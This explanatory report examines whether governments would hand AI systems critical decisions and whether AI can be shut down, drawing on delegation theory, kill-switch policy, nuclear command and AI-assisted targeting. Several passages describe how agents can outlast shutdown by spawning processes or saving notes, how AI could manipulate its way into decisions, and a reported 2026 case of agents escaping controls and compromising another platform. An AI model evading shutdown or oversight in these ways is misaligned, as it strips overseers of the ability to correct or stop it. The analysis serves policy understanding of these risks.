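# Whether governments would give AI systems control of critical decisions, and whether AI systems can be shut down

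## The two reassurances and the terms needed to examine them

Governments, companies and private users are giving artificial intelligence (AI) systems more and more work, including making some decisions. This raises the safety questions of whether a government would let a machine decide matters of war, policing or public money that people now decide, and whether people could switch off an AI system that did serious harm. Those who think the danger is exaggerated often answer that leaders guard their power too closely to hand it to software, and that somebody can always unplug a computer. Each answer serves as a backup for the other. If a government did come to rely on AI, a working off switch would still let it reverse course, and if the off switch failed, the leaders' caution would have kept the system away from anything vital.

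### Both claims at their strongest

The case for trusting leaders' self-interest starts from the kind of person who becomes a leader. *One Person, One Bot* (2025), a utopian proposal for redistributing political power with the help of AI, would need elected leaders to set up the scheme and then step aside. Yet it admits that people who put their energy into gaining power generally want to keep it. This admission is stronger evidence than the same remark from a sceptic, because the paper favours the transfer.

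An AI system might also take control by force, without being given it. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) thinks this is unlikely because seizing hard power (here, using military force to overthrow a government) is much harder than many people in AI safety suppose. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, whom Steckler quotes, holds the opposing view. She expects companies to hand more and more work to AI until governments and militaries "may fully depend on these systems", and thinks this dependence would make a seizure possible.

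A lot therefore depends on what governments will have done beforehand, and leaders' desire for power does not settle that. A ruler who would never accept a machine as a superior may be happy to have one as a subordinate, and may hand it one task after another. *One Person, One Bot* also describes AI as a new form of power that, left as it is, will make the powerful more powerful. If that is right, wanting to keep power is a reason to use AI. The claim about leaders is therefore a strong reason to doubt that they would abdicate, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they would delegate.

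The claim about unplugging has expert support. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Vermeer calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" and says, "You literally unplug a cable." Where a company controls the servers, cutting their power or network connection may be enough, and Vermeer believes such local measures could have dealt with the incidents seen so far. But he calls doing the same globally "an almost impossible thing to do". The reassurance therefore holds for a system in a known location whose owner is willing to act, and it is weaker if either condition fails.

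### From Turing to Trump

The idea of controlling a thinking machine through its power supply is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing asked where people would stand if machines came to think more intelligently than they do. He allowed that people might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but he hardly meant this as comfort, since the sentence begins with "even if" and ends with the human species feeling "greatly humbled". AI researchers know the passage partly because *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quoted it at the start of a mathematical study of whether a robot would let a person switch it off.

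Turing gave the third of five talks by British computing pioneers. Jones (2004) recounts in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* that speakers repeatedly assured listeners that the work was not leading to "electronic brains", and that Turing was the exception. Douglas Hartree, who spoke first, said that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". Turing agreed that a machine does only what people order it to do, but saw no need to suppose that people know the consequences of an order when they give it. This also matters for shutdown, because someone who cannot foresee the consequences may not know when to switch the machine off.

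Nine years later the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), turned this into an argument. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) entirely rejects the popular belief that a machine made by people stays "at any time open to human interference". Broadly, Wiener reasoned that machines do some things much faster than people, so although people may be able to work out in principle why a machine did what it did, the explanation can come long after the machine has finished. Stopping a machine is a feedback action, which requires information as well as a means of stopping it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because the body sends no signals about its own position. He concluded that with a fast enough machine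 "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

One of the paper's examples is a bottle factory that its owner has programmed for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory's off switch works and the owner has months to press it, but sees no reason to until it is too late to help.

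Wiener also doubted the reassurance about leaders, and thought it quite possible that states would use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Such machines would have to learn from war games, and if the games' scoring differed from what the country wanted, a machine might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points. The evidence available in 1960 was thin, consisting of draughts programs that could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. But the argument depends on speed and missing information, so it would apply even to a machine much less clever than its operator.

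Presidents have nonetheless continued to offer the reassurance that AI can be shut down. In 2016 President Barack Obama joked in an interview that somebody should stay close to the power cord. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026), an Axios report of 10 September, quotes President Donald Trump saying of such machines that we "always have something to stop them", namely "a little gear". Four days later, Trump wrote on social media that the only control AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to an Associated Press report in Salina Post, *What President Trump says is enough to contain rogue AI* (2026). This combines the two reassurances, since on that view the leader keeps the decision and also holds the switch.

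### How a frontier model runs

Scribner answers the president's remark by pointing out that companies can turn off individual servers, but a powerful AI system runs across many machines and has no single plug.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use. To run the model, an operator loads them into the memory of specialised chips in a data centre, usually splitting them across several chips because one cannot hold them all. Software converts a user's text into numbers, computes with the weights, and produces the reply a fragment of a word at a time.

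The operator can load the same file onto many groups of chips, in more than one data centre, and send each request to whichever group is free. Many copies of the model can therefore run at once, each independent of the others. If a server fails, the operator's software sends its traffic elsewhere. Engineers build services this way so that a broken machine will not interrupt them, which also means that unplugging one machine has very little effect. Anyone else who has the weights and enough computers can run the model too. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer can shut down only the copies it runs itself.

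A model by itself only produces output such as text. An agent is a model set up to take actions on computers over many steps. A surrounding program, called a harness, gives the model a task, reads its output, carries out any commands in it, such as opening a page, running code or sending a message, then returns the results to the model and repeats the process. To do useful work, the agent needs accounts, passwords and access keys. The harness may run on a customer's computers while the model runs on the developer's, so two companies can each run part of the same agent. Cutting off access to the model, stopping the harness or revoking the passwords will usually halt the agent. But by then it may have started other programs, or saved notes that a new copy of the model can use to continue the work.

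### Four degrees of delegation

Delegation means letting someone or something else make a decision, with or without keeping the right to overrule it. A public agency with the power to freeze a bank account when it suspects fraud can illustrate the different degrees of delegation.

1. The machine advises. It reports that an account looks suspicious, and an official decides what to do.
2. The machine proposes and a person approves. It drafts the freezing order, which takes effect only when an official signs.
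3. The machine acts and a person may veto. It freezes the account at once, and an official has, say, a day to lift the order.
4. The machine acts alone. It freezes the account and nobody reviews the case.

"Human in the loop" means that a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. The largest step in the list is from approval to veto, because it changes what happens when the official does nothing. If the official is ill, busy or asleep, the account stays open under approval but stays frozen under a veto. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues include a similar distinction in their model, where a robot can either announce an action and wait for the human's answer or act without consulting the human. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, makes the same distinction between recommending and executing. It argues that permission to act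 directly can change how fast and how far the consequences spread and whether anyone can undo them, and that it removes a chance to review the decision first.

A decision may sit at one degree under an organisation's rules and at another in daily practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that approval is meaningful only if reviewers have adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. Suppose the fraud system drafts 400 orders a day and one official signs them. Working eight hours without a break, the official has 72 seconds for each order. The official is still in the loop, but the machine is making most of the decisions. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong, also shifts decisions to the machine.

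Political scientists study this problem through principal-agent theory, which covers what happens when one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent, in the older sense of anyone who acts on another's behalf). *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) applies the theory to public administration. Principals look for capable agents, but an agent who knows far more than the principal is difficult to monitor or override, and can end up with power over the principal. AI makes this worse because most AI systems are opaque even to specialists, and governments often depend on outside vendors for them. A minister could truthfully say that no AI system has authority in the department, even if officials there sign whatever the system drafts.

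### What switching off can mean

A kill switch, or off switch, is any prepared means of quickly stopping an AI system. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that such switches are already standard in fields such as industrial safety, where emergency systems halt a refinery or a chemical plant when conditions become hazardous. Legislators use the term more loosely. Hall reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that was in a US congressional committee in mid-September 2026, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. Throttling, suspending, shutting down and erasing a model are four different acts.

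| Action | What the operator does | What is left | Can the operator reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Slows or restricts the system, for example by capping requests or removing internet access | A running system that can do less | Yes, by lifting the limit |
| Suspending access | Blocks users, accounts or passwords | The weights, and possibly processes still running | Yes, by restoring access |
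| Stopping a running process | Ends the computation on particular machines | The weights and any saved files | Mostly; a new copy can start, but unsaved work is lost |
| Deleting weights | Erases the file | Any copy held elsewhere | Not if every copy is gone |

Deleting the weights is often not the most thorough of these measures. A process that has already loaded the weights into memory can keep running after the operator erases the file, so someone must also stop the process. Anyone who has a copy on another computer can start the model again. If no copy survives, the developer has to repeat the training at great expense and will get a similar model, not the same one. The 2026 suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5, which a government brought about, was a milder and reversible measure.

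None of the four undoes what the system has already done, such as sending a payment or publishing a secret. Stopping the system can also cause damage if it is halfway through altering a database or is controlling equipment that needs constant adjustment. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School whom Hall interviewed, is sceptical of a single switch and speaks instead of an "ecosystem of actions" that can stop, isolate and "safely degrade" a system. Kahana adds that none of this will work unless a company has settled its emergency policies in advance.

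### Three reasons to want a shutdown

The right response depends on what has gone wrong. In a case of misuse, a person directs the system towards harm and the system complies, so the operator can often solve the problem by shutting that person out. Feldgoise and colleagues list blocking the offender's internet address and restricting access to the model among the possible measures, and neither has to affect other users.

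In an ordinary malfunction, the system has a bug or its instructions were badly framed, as in Wiener's bottle factory, but nothing in the system works against the person trying to switch it off. The methods of industrial safety therefore carry over fairly well. Operators notice the fault, stop the process, repair it and start again. The hard parts are noticing the fault in time and doing without the system during the repair.

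Loss of control means that human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. The system may act in ways that defeat the switch, and its operator may not know where it is running or that anything is wrong. Scribner recounts that in 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that if an agent escapes without its operator's knowledge, responders may need to use several broader switches at once, which would require more coordination between the organisations that own them and cause more disruption to everyone else.

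These categories overlap in practice. If a criminal instructs an agent to copy itself to other machines, the incident begins as misuse and can end as loss of control. In the first hour of an incident, a responder may see only strange traffic that would fit any of the three categories.

Loss of control can also happen without an escape. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, which summarizes one line of reasoning about existential risk, describes two routes. In the first, AI systems use their superior decision-making to manipulate situations and so make decisions nobody meant to give them. In the second, people deliberately hand most decisions to AI systems because the systems have become much better at making them. An off switch is designed for emergencies, and the second route may never produce an emergency. Each transfer looks sensible to the people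 approving it, and by the time people want the decisions back, they may no longer have the staff or skill to make them.

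## Why a government would keep a decision or give it away

Governments handed over decisions step by step long before AI. Legislatures leave details to agencies, and ministers leave cases to officials. Political scientists have worked out in some detail when a leader who wants to stay in charge will delegate. Their theory is about human agents, but it depends mostly on how much an agent knows and how far its aims differ from the leader's, so it extends fairly easily to machines.

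Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, compare the US Congress to a firm choosing whether to make a part or buy it. Writing a detailed law takes time and expertise that legislators may lack. If they leave the details to an agency, they lose some control, because the agency may want something different. On this account, Congress delegates until losing more control would be worse than writing the remaining details itself.

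### When delegation pays

Suppose a health minister has to order vaccine for next winter. The country will need m + e doses, where m is the minister's best estimate and e is an unknown error. The error averages zero, and its average square, or variance, is s². Let the harm be the square of the gap between the doses ordered and the doses needed, so that big mistakes count for much more than small ones. If the minister orders q doses, the expected harm is (q − m)² + s². This is smallest when the minister orders m doses, which leaves an expected harm of s².

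Now suppose an agent, human or machine, knows e but wants to order b more doses than the minister would want. It orders m + e + b, and the harm is b² whatever the value of e. The minister therefore gains by delegating when b² is less than s².

If the minister's estimate is typically wrong by 4 million doses, s² is 16 (counting in millions). The minister should delegate to an agent that over-orders by 3 million, because the harm of 9 is less than 16, but should keep the decision if the agent over-orders by 5 million, which causes a harm of 25.

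Leaders may also value holding a decision for its own sake. If v is that value, in the same units as the harm, a leader is better off delegating only when b² + v is less than s². With a bias of 3 million doses and an s² of 16, a minister delegates if v is 5, because 9 + 5 is less than 16, but keeps the decision if v is 10, because 9 + 10 is more than 16.

A real system will also make forecasting errors. If these have variance r² and are unrelated to its bias, the condition becomes b² + r² + v < s². Suppose a minister values the decision at 8 and the system has a bias of 1 million doses. When r² is 9, the total is 18 and the minister keeps the decision. If a better version lowers r² to 4, the total falls to 13 and the minister hands the decision over, while still valuing it at 8. The main weakness in the claim that leaders guard their power too closely to delegate is that a leader who refuses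 to delegate to a mediocre system may delegate to a good one without valuing power any less.

The minister has to act on an estimate of the bias, which may be wrong. If the minister believes the bias is 3 million but it is really 6 million, delegation causes a harm of 36, more than twice the harm that the minister's own guess would have caused. Uncertainty about the bias also matters, even when the average bias is zero. A system that is equally likely to over-order or under-order by 5 million still causes a harm of 25.

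Squaring the gap is mostly a convenience. If harm rose in proportion to the gap, and the need was equally likely to be 4 million above or below the estimate, the minister would still delegate to an agent with a bias under 4 million. *Spatial Models of Delegation* (Bendor and Meirowitz, 2004) shows that surprisingly few results in this literature depend on leaders disliking risk. Many more depend on the assumption that uncertainty is the same whichever policy the leader picks. That assumption often fails, since a government usually knows more about the effects of its present policy than about those of a new one. A leader who can fall back on a familiar policy has less to gain from an expert.

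A minister could also get a forecast from the AI system and then place the vaccine order personally. If the forecast isn't slanted, the minister gets the system's knowledge without its bias, which is better than delegating the decision. This is a strong argument for keeping AI systems in an advisory role, and the arrangement works well for one large vaccine order. It works badly when there are hundreds of decisions a day, when an answer is needed within seconds, or when the minister cannot tell whether the advice is slanted.

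### Reasons to hold on

Epstein and O'Halloran use tax as their example of a decision that legislators keep. Congress writes tax law in great detail, although this is laborious, because the detail lets it give a particular industry a tax break and benefit politically. In the model, v is large for such decisions. Leaders would presumably keep control of appointments and pardons for similar reasons. But many routine government decisions bring no such benefit, and for those v may be close to zero.

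Accountability is another reason to keep a decision. The legal scholar David Schoenbrod, whom Epstein and O'Halloran quote, complains that delegation "severs the link between the legislator's vote and the law". A leader who expects voters to blame the government for an AI system's mistakes has good reason to keep the decision, particularly if voters already distrust AI.

The law restrains delegation less than one might expect. In the United States, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but Epstein and O'Halloran say that a reference to some standard of reasonableness easily satisfies this. Albania has an AI minister, so the law does not keep machines out of public office everywhere. Legislators do attach conditions to the power they delegate. Epstein and O'Halloran examined 257 major US laws from 1947 to the early 1990s and found that, on average, 28% of a law's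 main provisions gave discretion to the executive. Of these laws, 79% set requirements for how agencies make rules, 55% required reports and half set time limits, but only 7% provided for direct oversight.

Congress can manage with so little direct oversight partly because it relies on what political scientists call fire alarms, which are complaints from the people and groups that an agency's decisions affect. This takes Congress little effort, and it works when those people know that the agency has harmed them. It may work less well when an agency uses an AI system, because someone who loses a benefit may not know that the system had any part in the decision.

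### Reasons to let go

Expertise and workload are the standard explanations for delegation. *Subdelegating Powers*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, lists both among the prominent theories of why Congress delegates. Speed is another reason to delegate when waiting for a person would do harm, as in stopping a cyberattack or, more controversially, using weapons.

Governments can also delegate decisions to avoid blame, even when this makes the decisions worse. Legislators get little credit when flights go well and intense scrutiny when one crashes, so Epstein and O'Halloran expect Congress to delegate airline safety even if it had unlimited time. Fox and Jordan's *Delegation and accountability* uses a model of elections to show that politicians can gain some plausible deniability by handing policy to an expert. In the vaccine example, v is negative when the minister would rather not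 hold the decision. If v is −5, the minister will accept a system whose bias causes a harm of 20, although the minister's own guess would cause only 16.

Perhaps most importantly, leaders have already given most decisions away. A president does not personally assess benefit claims or inspect aircraft. For such work, the choice is between a human official and a machine, and v is largely irrelevant because the leader gave up the decision long ago. The leader will compare the official's bias and errors with the machine's. Other things being equal, leaders usually pick the agent whose aims are closest to their own, which political scientists call the ally principle. A system that does what the leader wants, and never leaks or resigns, could look like an ideal agent.

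*The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo, 2010) describes two problems with the ally principle. First, tests on American data have given mixed results. Some found that legislators delegate less when the other party holds the executive, and others found no such link. Second, leaders delegate to organisations, where a subordinate makes a first decision and a boss can change it with some time and effort.

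The trouble of overruling a subordinate matters a great deal when an official supervises a machine. Suppose harm is again the square of the gap, and overruling the subordinate is as bad for the boss as a harm of 4. The boss will then leave alone any outcome within 2 units of the ideal, because the harm is no greater than the trouble of fixing it. In Jo's model, a subordinate that knows this gets exactly what it wants if its aim lies within those 2 units. Otherwise it goes as far as it can without provoking a correction. Jo had civil servants in mind, but part of this applies even to an AI system that is not strategic. Any bias too small to be worth correcting will stay in the decisions, and the busier the official is, the larger that bias can be.

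### Whether central banks are a fair comparison

Many governments have given up the power to set interest rates, although it is valuable to politicians. The usual explanation is a commitment problem. A government that sets rates itself is tempted to cut them before an election. Businesses and workers expect this and raise prices and wages in advance, so the country gets more inflation without lasting growth. Promising restraint does little to help, because everybody knows the government can break its promise. Giving the decision to a central bank that dislikes inflation more than the government does makes the promise believable, and also constrains later governments. *Theories of Delegation in Political Science* (Bendor, Glazer and Hammond, 2000) cites a classic statement of this argument, a 1985 paper by the economist Kenneth Rogoff. The government chooses the central bank because of its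 bias against inflation, whereas the agent's bias was a drawback in the vaccine example.

Central banks show that political leaders sometimes give away a decision they value, but they are much weaker evidence that leaders would give an AI system similar independence. A central bank has a narrow task, and anyone can compare its results with published inflation figures. Its leaders have known views, explain themselves to legislators and serve fixed terms. Its mistakes usually take months to do their damage. Governments also keep some control. The British Treasury, for example, sets the Bank of England's inflation target and has a legal power to direct the Bank in extreme economic circumstances. Central banks would be a fair parallel for an AI system that ran one narrow programme under similar conditions, but not for one with broad authority and poorly understood aims.

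Delegation works as a commitment only if it is hard to reverse. A government that gave a decision to an AI system to bind its successors would therefore want the system to be hard to shut down.

### How an off switch changes the choice

A leader who trusts an AI system's off switch has less reason to be careful about giving the system control, so the switch can weaken the caution it is meant to back up.

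Suppose that delegating a decision brings a guaranteed gain of 5 and a 10% chance of a disaster with a loss of 100. Keeping the decision is worth 0. A working off switch prevents the whole loss, and using it has no downside.

| Situation | Chance of a disaster that nobody stops | Expected loss | Value of delegating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No switch | 10% | 10 | −5 |
| The government believes the switch works 80% of the time | 2% | 2 | +3 |
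| The switch really works 30% of the time | 7% | 7 | −2 |

A government will delegate the decision if it thinks the switch is more than 50% reliable. If it trusts the switch too much, it delegates and ends up at −2, whereas without a switch it would have kept the decision and ended up at 0. The country is then worse off for having the switch, even though the switch prevents some disasters.

This is an argument against untested switches, since a switch that really worked 80% of the time would make delegation worthwhile. Even then, the table overstates the value of delegating, because it leaves out the loss that using a switch usually causes. If each successful shutdown caused a loss of 20, the value of delegating with this switch would fall from 3 to 1.4. A false sense of safety also does more damage as governments delegate more. If both the gain and the possible loss doubled, the government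 would expect to gain 6 but would actually lose 4 on average.

### What the British government proposes

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations should unite behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

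- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

The first guardrail covers both things Wiener thought were needed to stop a machine, information and a means of acting on it. But it does not list any decisions that only a person may make. A system that acts unless an official vetoes it could satisfy the guardrail, provided the official notices in time. A government could therefore sign the compact and still delegate many decisions to AI systems.

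Burnham was mainly worried about AI systems that build better AI systems without human direction. He read the committee part of a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government's body for testing AI, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The institute wrote that it was "highly uncertain" how far this process would go. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the institute found "significant limitations" in present safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. A government with that advice has little basis for assuming that its switch works 80% of the time.

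A House of Lords Library briefing describes loss of control as "passive" when people stop exercising proper oversight. The British government is publicly committed to human control, but the need for speed gives it a reason to rely on AI. The Prime Minister's Office says the speed and nature of a recent attack on the work and pensions ministry suggested that AI tools had enabled it, and the government is funding AI-powered cyber defences.

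### What the public would accept

When surveys ask about particular decisions, most people do not want AI to have the final say. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on parole, loans, hiring, college admission or priority for a medical procedure. Depending on the decision, between 45% and 54% did not want AI used at all. The sample was not random, although the researchers weighted it to match the population. In June 2026, YouGov asked 1,126 US adult citizens from its opt-in panel what they would let AI do without human review, and 57% said they would "definitely" not let it choose military targets and fire weapons.

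Broader questions about government can get very different answers. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) reports a survey of 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39, of whom 41% supported giving an advanced AI system authority over most public policy decisions and 49% opposed it. In the same survey, 35% would give such a system control of the world's largest militaries.

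The poll's wording probably raised support. The policy question, printed in The Washington Times (2025), opens with "If AI continues to improve", so people were being asked to imagine a better system than the present one. The military question gave reducing deaths from war as the aim. The Heartland Institute, a free-market group that sponsored the poll, presented the results as a warning. Still, the idea had some support before chatbots were common. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reports a poll of 2,500 adults in seven European countries, in which a quarter preferred AI to politicians for policy decisions.

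In the ninth round of Global Dialogues, an international survey run by the Collective Intelligence Project, 36.6% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. But 65.8% said that AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than people. The round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, recruited online and mostly under 35, so it does not represent the world's population. The project's earlier summary, *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, found that agreement with the first statement rose slightly with each round between March and August 2025.

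Few respondents wanted anyone else to settle community matters for them, whether an AI (3.7%) or another person (8.4%). About half preferred to decide for themselves with an AI explaining the issues. Most people already live under decisions that others make, so their dislike of delegation has done little to prevent it.

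## Decisions in war and over nuclear weapons

Governments have promised human control over the use of nuclear weapons more firmly than over any other decision. When President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser called it the first such statement by the two countries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have made this promise in some form.

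### What the nuclear promises bind anyone to

The Biden-Xi statement is a line in an account of a meeting, and no treaty backs it. Neither country can inspect the other's systems, and later leaders may abandon the statement.

The US Congress has gone slightly further. Its defence law for fiscal 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders, but attached no penalty. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would forbid the military from using AI to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A Senate committee approved the bill on 10 June 2026 (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*), but the prohibition will bind the military only if the bill becomes law with that clause intact.

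On 1 December 2025 the United Nations adopted its first resolution on AI in the systems that detect a nuclear attack and carry orders to the missiles. According to the United Nations record, the General Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of these systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated, though such resolutions do not legally bind states. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among the opponents, and China, India and Pakistan among the abstainers.

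Four of those opponents had promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use. Their votes do not necessarily contradict that promise, because the resolution covers much more than the decision to launch. A government could leave that decision to its president and still want AI to interpret radar signals or rank the possible responses. The United States also opposed a wider resolution on military AI, which passed 167 to 5. Its delegation objected that the wider resolution risked "creating a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

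The promises are narrow, which matters because a president might have only minutes to respond to a reported attack. If an AI system has judged that the attack is real and listed the possible responses, the president still makes the decision, but has little besides the system's output to base it on.

### Perimeter

Perimeter, a system that the Soviet Union put into service in 1985, is the closest any state is known to have come to delegating a nuclear launch. Western writers often call it Dead Hand. Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could kill them before they ordered retaliation, and Perimeter was a way to retaliate without them.

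Most public knowledge of the system comes from former Soviet officers, including Valery Yarynich, who worked on it, so the details are uncertain. By their account, it worked as follows:

1. The leadership switched the system on in a crisis. In peacetime it stayed dormant.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as flashes, tremors and radiation.
3. If the sensors found them, the system checked its links to the military's General Staff. If the links worked, commanders there kept the decision.
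4. If the links were dead, the authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers chose to launch, special rockets flew across the country and transmitted the launch order to the surviving missiles.

The leaders therefore still decided whether to switch the system on, and the officers still decided whether to launch. Yarynich said that the Soviet Union considered and rejected a version without the officers, although some other accounts describe a fully automatic mode.

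Perimeter fits the theory of delegation well. The leaders would give up the decision only if they were dead or cut off, so even a ruler who guarded power jealously lost nothing. Yarynich also thought the system made a mistaken war less likely, because a leader who received an unclear warning could switch it on and wait instead of launching at once. But it removed a safeguard, because nobody above the bunker could call off the launch once the links had failed.

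### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

For weapons in general, the main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains how the directive distinguishes such weapons from two other kinds.

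| Kind of weapon | Who selects the target? | What happens if the operator does nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous (human in the loop) | The operator | The weapon does not attack |
| Human-supervised (human on the loop) | The weapon, while an operator watches and can halt it | The attack goes ahead |
| Fully autonomous (human out of the loop) | The weapon | The attack goes ahead |

The directive allows all three. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Suppose a commander sends a group of drones to destroy any radar they find in a certain valley during the next hour. The commander has judged that the valley holds enemy radars and few civilians, and that the attack is lawful. That may be enough human judgment to satisfy the directive, even though nobody approves the individual targets. The Congressional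 Research Service says that the requirement does not mean a human is in the loop. Its *Defense Primer* on the subject quotes a US government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term".

Officials sometimes describe the rule as stricter than it is. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may be true of past practice, but the directive does not require a human in the loop.

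The directive also has exceptions. Senior officials must generally review and approve fully autonomous weapons, but the department can waive this review "in cases of urgent military need" (Human Rights Watch, 2023). In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the review. The directive, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, does not apply to cyber operations or to systems that are not weapons, so software that only recommends targets seems to fall largely outside it. The House version of the defence bill would fill this gap by requiring guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

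The directive is department policy, not law, so the defence secretary can rewrite it, although Congress requires notice of any change within 30 days. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* of 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a new version within 90 days. He also told the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The journal also reports that Senator Mark Kelly had put a provision in the Senate bill that would write the existing directive into law.

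The legislators who want such limits also want the weapons. Liang reports that the Senate committee emphasised human judgment while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

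Other countries are also keeping open the option of using autonomous weapons. In 2024 a UN committee backed a resolution on these weapons by 161 votes to 3. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) notes that in the full Assembly, Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed the resolution and 15 states abstained, including China, India, Israel and Ukraine, and that many of the 15 were investing heavily in military AI.

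### How an AI-supported strike works

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, AI mostly helped people choose targets. The main American system was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a critical commentary, reports that Maven analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to find possible targets. It cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

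The software combines the data and marks possible targets on a digital map. Analysts compare each one with what the military already knows about the site. Planners then choose a weapon and estimate the danger to civilians, and a commander approves or rejects the strike. After a strike, analysts should check what it hit. Generative AI may add a step. In March 2026 a defence official described how staff might give a chatbot a list of targets and ask which to strike first, and how people would then vet the answer, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026).

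*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a *Newsweek* analysis (O'Connor, 2026), reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The number of strikes alone cannot show how carefully people reviewed the targets. One officer reviewing the first 1,000 over 24 hours without a break would have had 86 seconds for each. But many people work at once, and fifty teams sharing the work would have had 72 minutes for each target. Planners can also prepare targets long before a war.

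People who have studied the process disagree about how much human control remains. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, says operators' time for review is "exceedingly small", which makes meaningful human control increasingly difficult. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgment remained central to targeting and that AI changed how people exercised it. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, accepts that algorithms do not simply replace people, but warns that because people and machines work at different speeds, the technology may end up "driving human decision-making".

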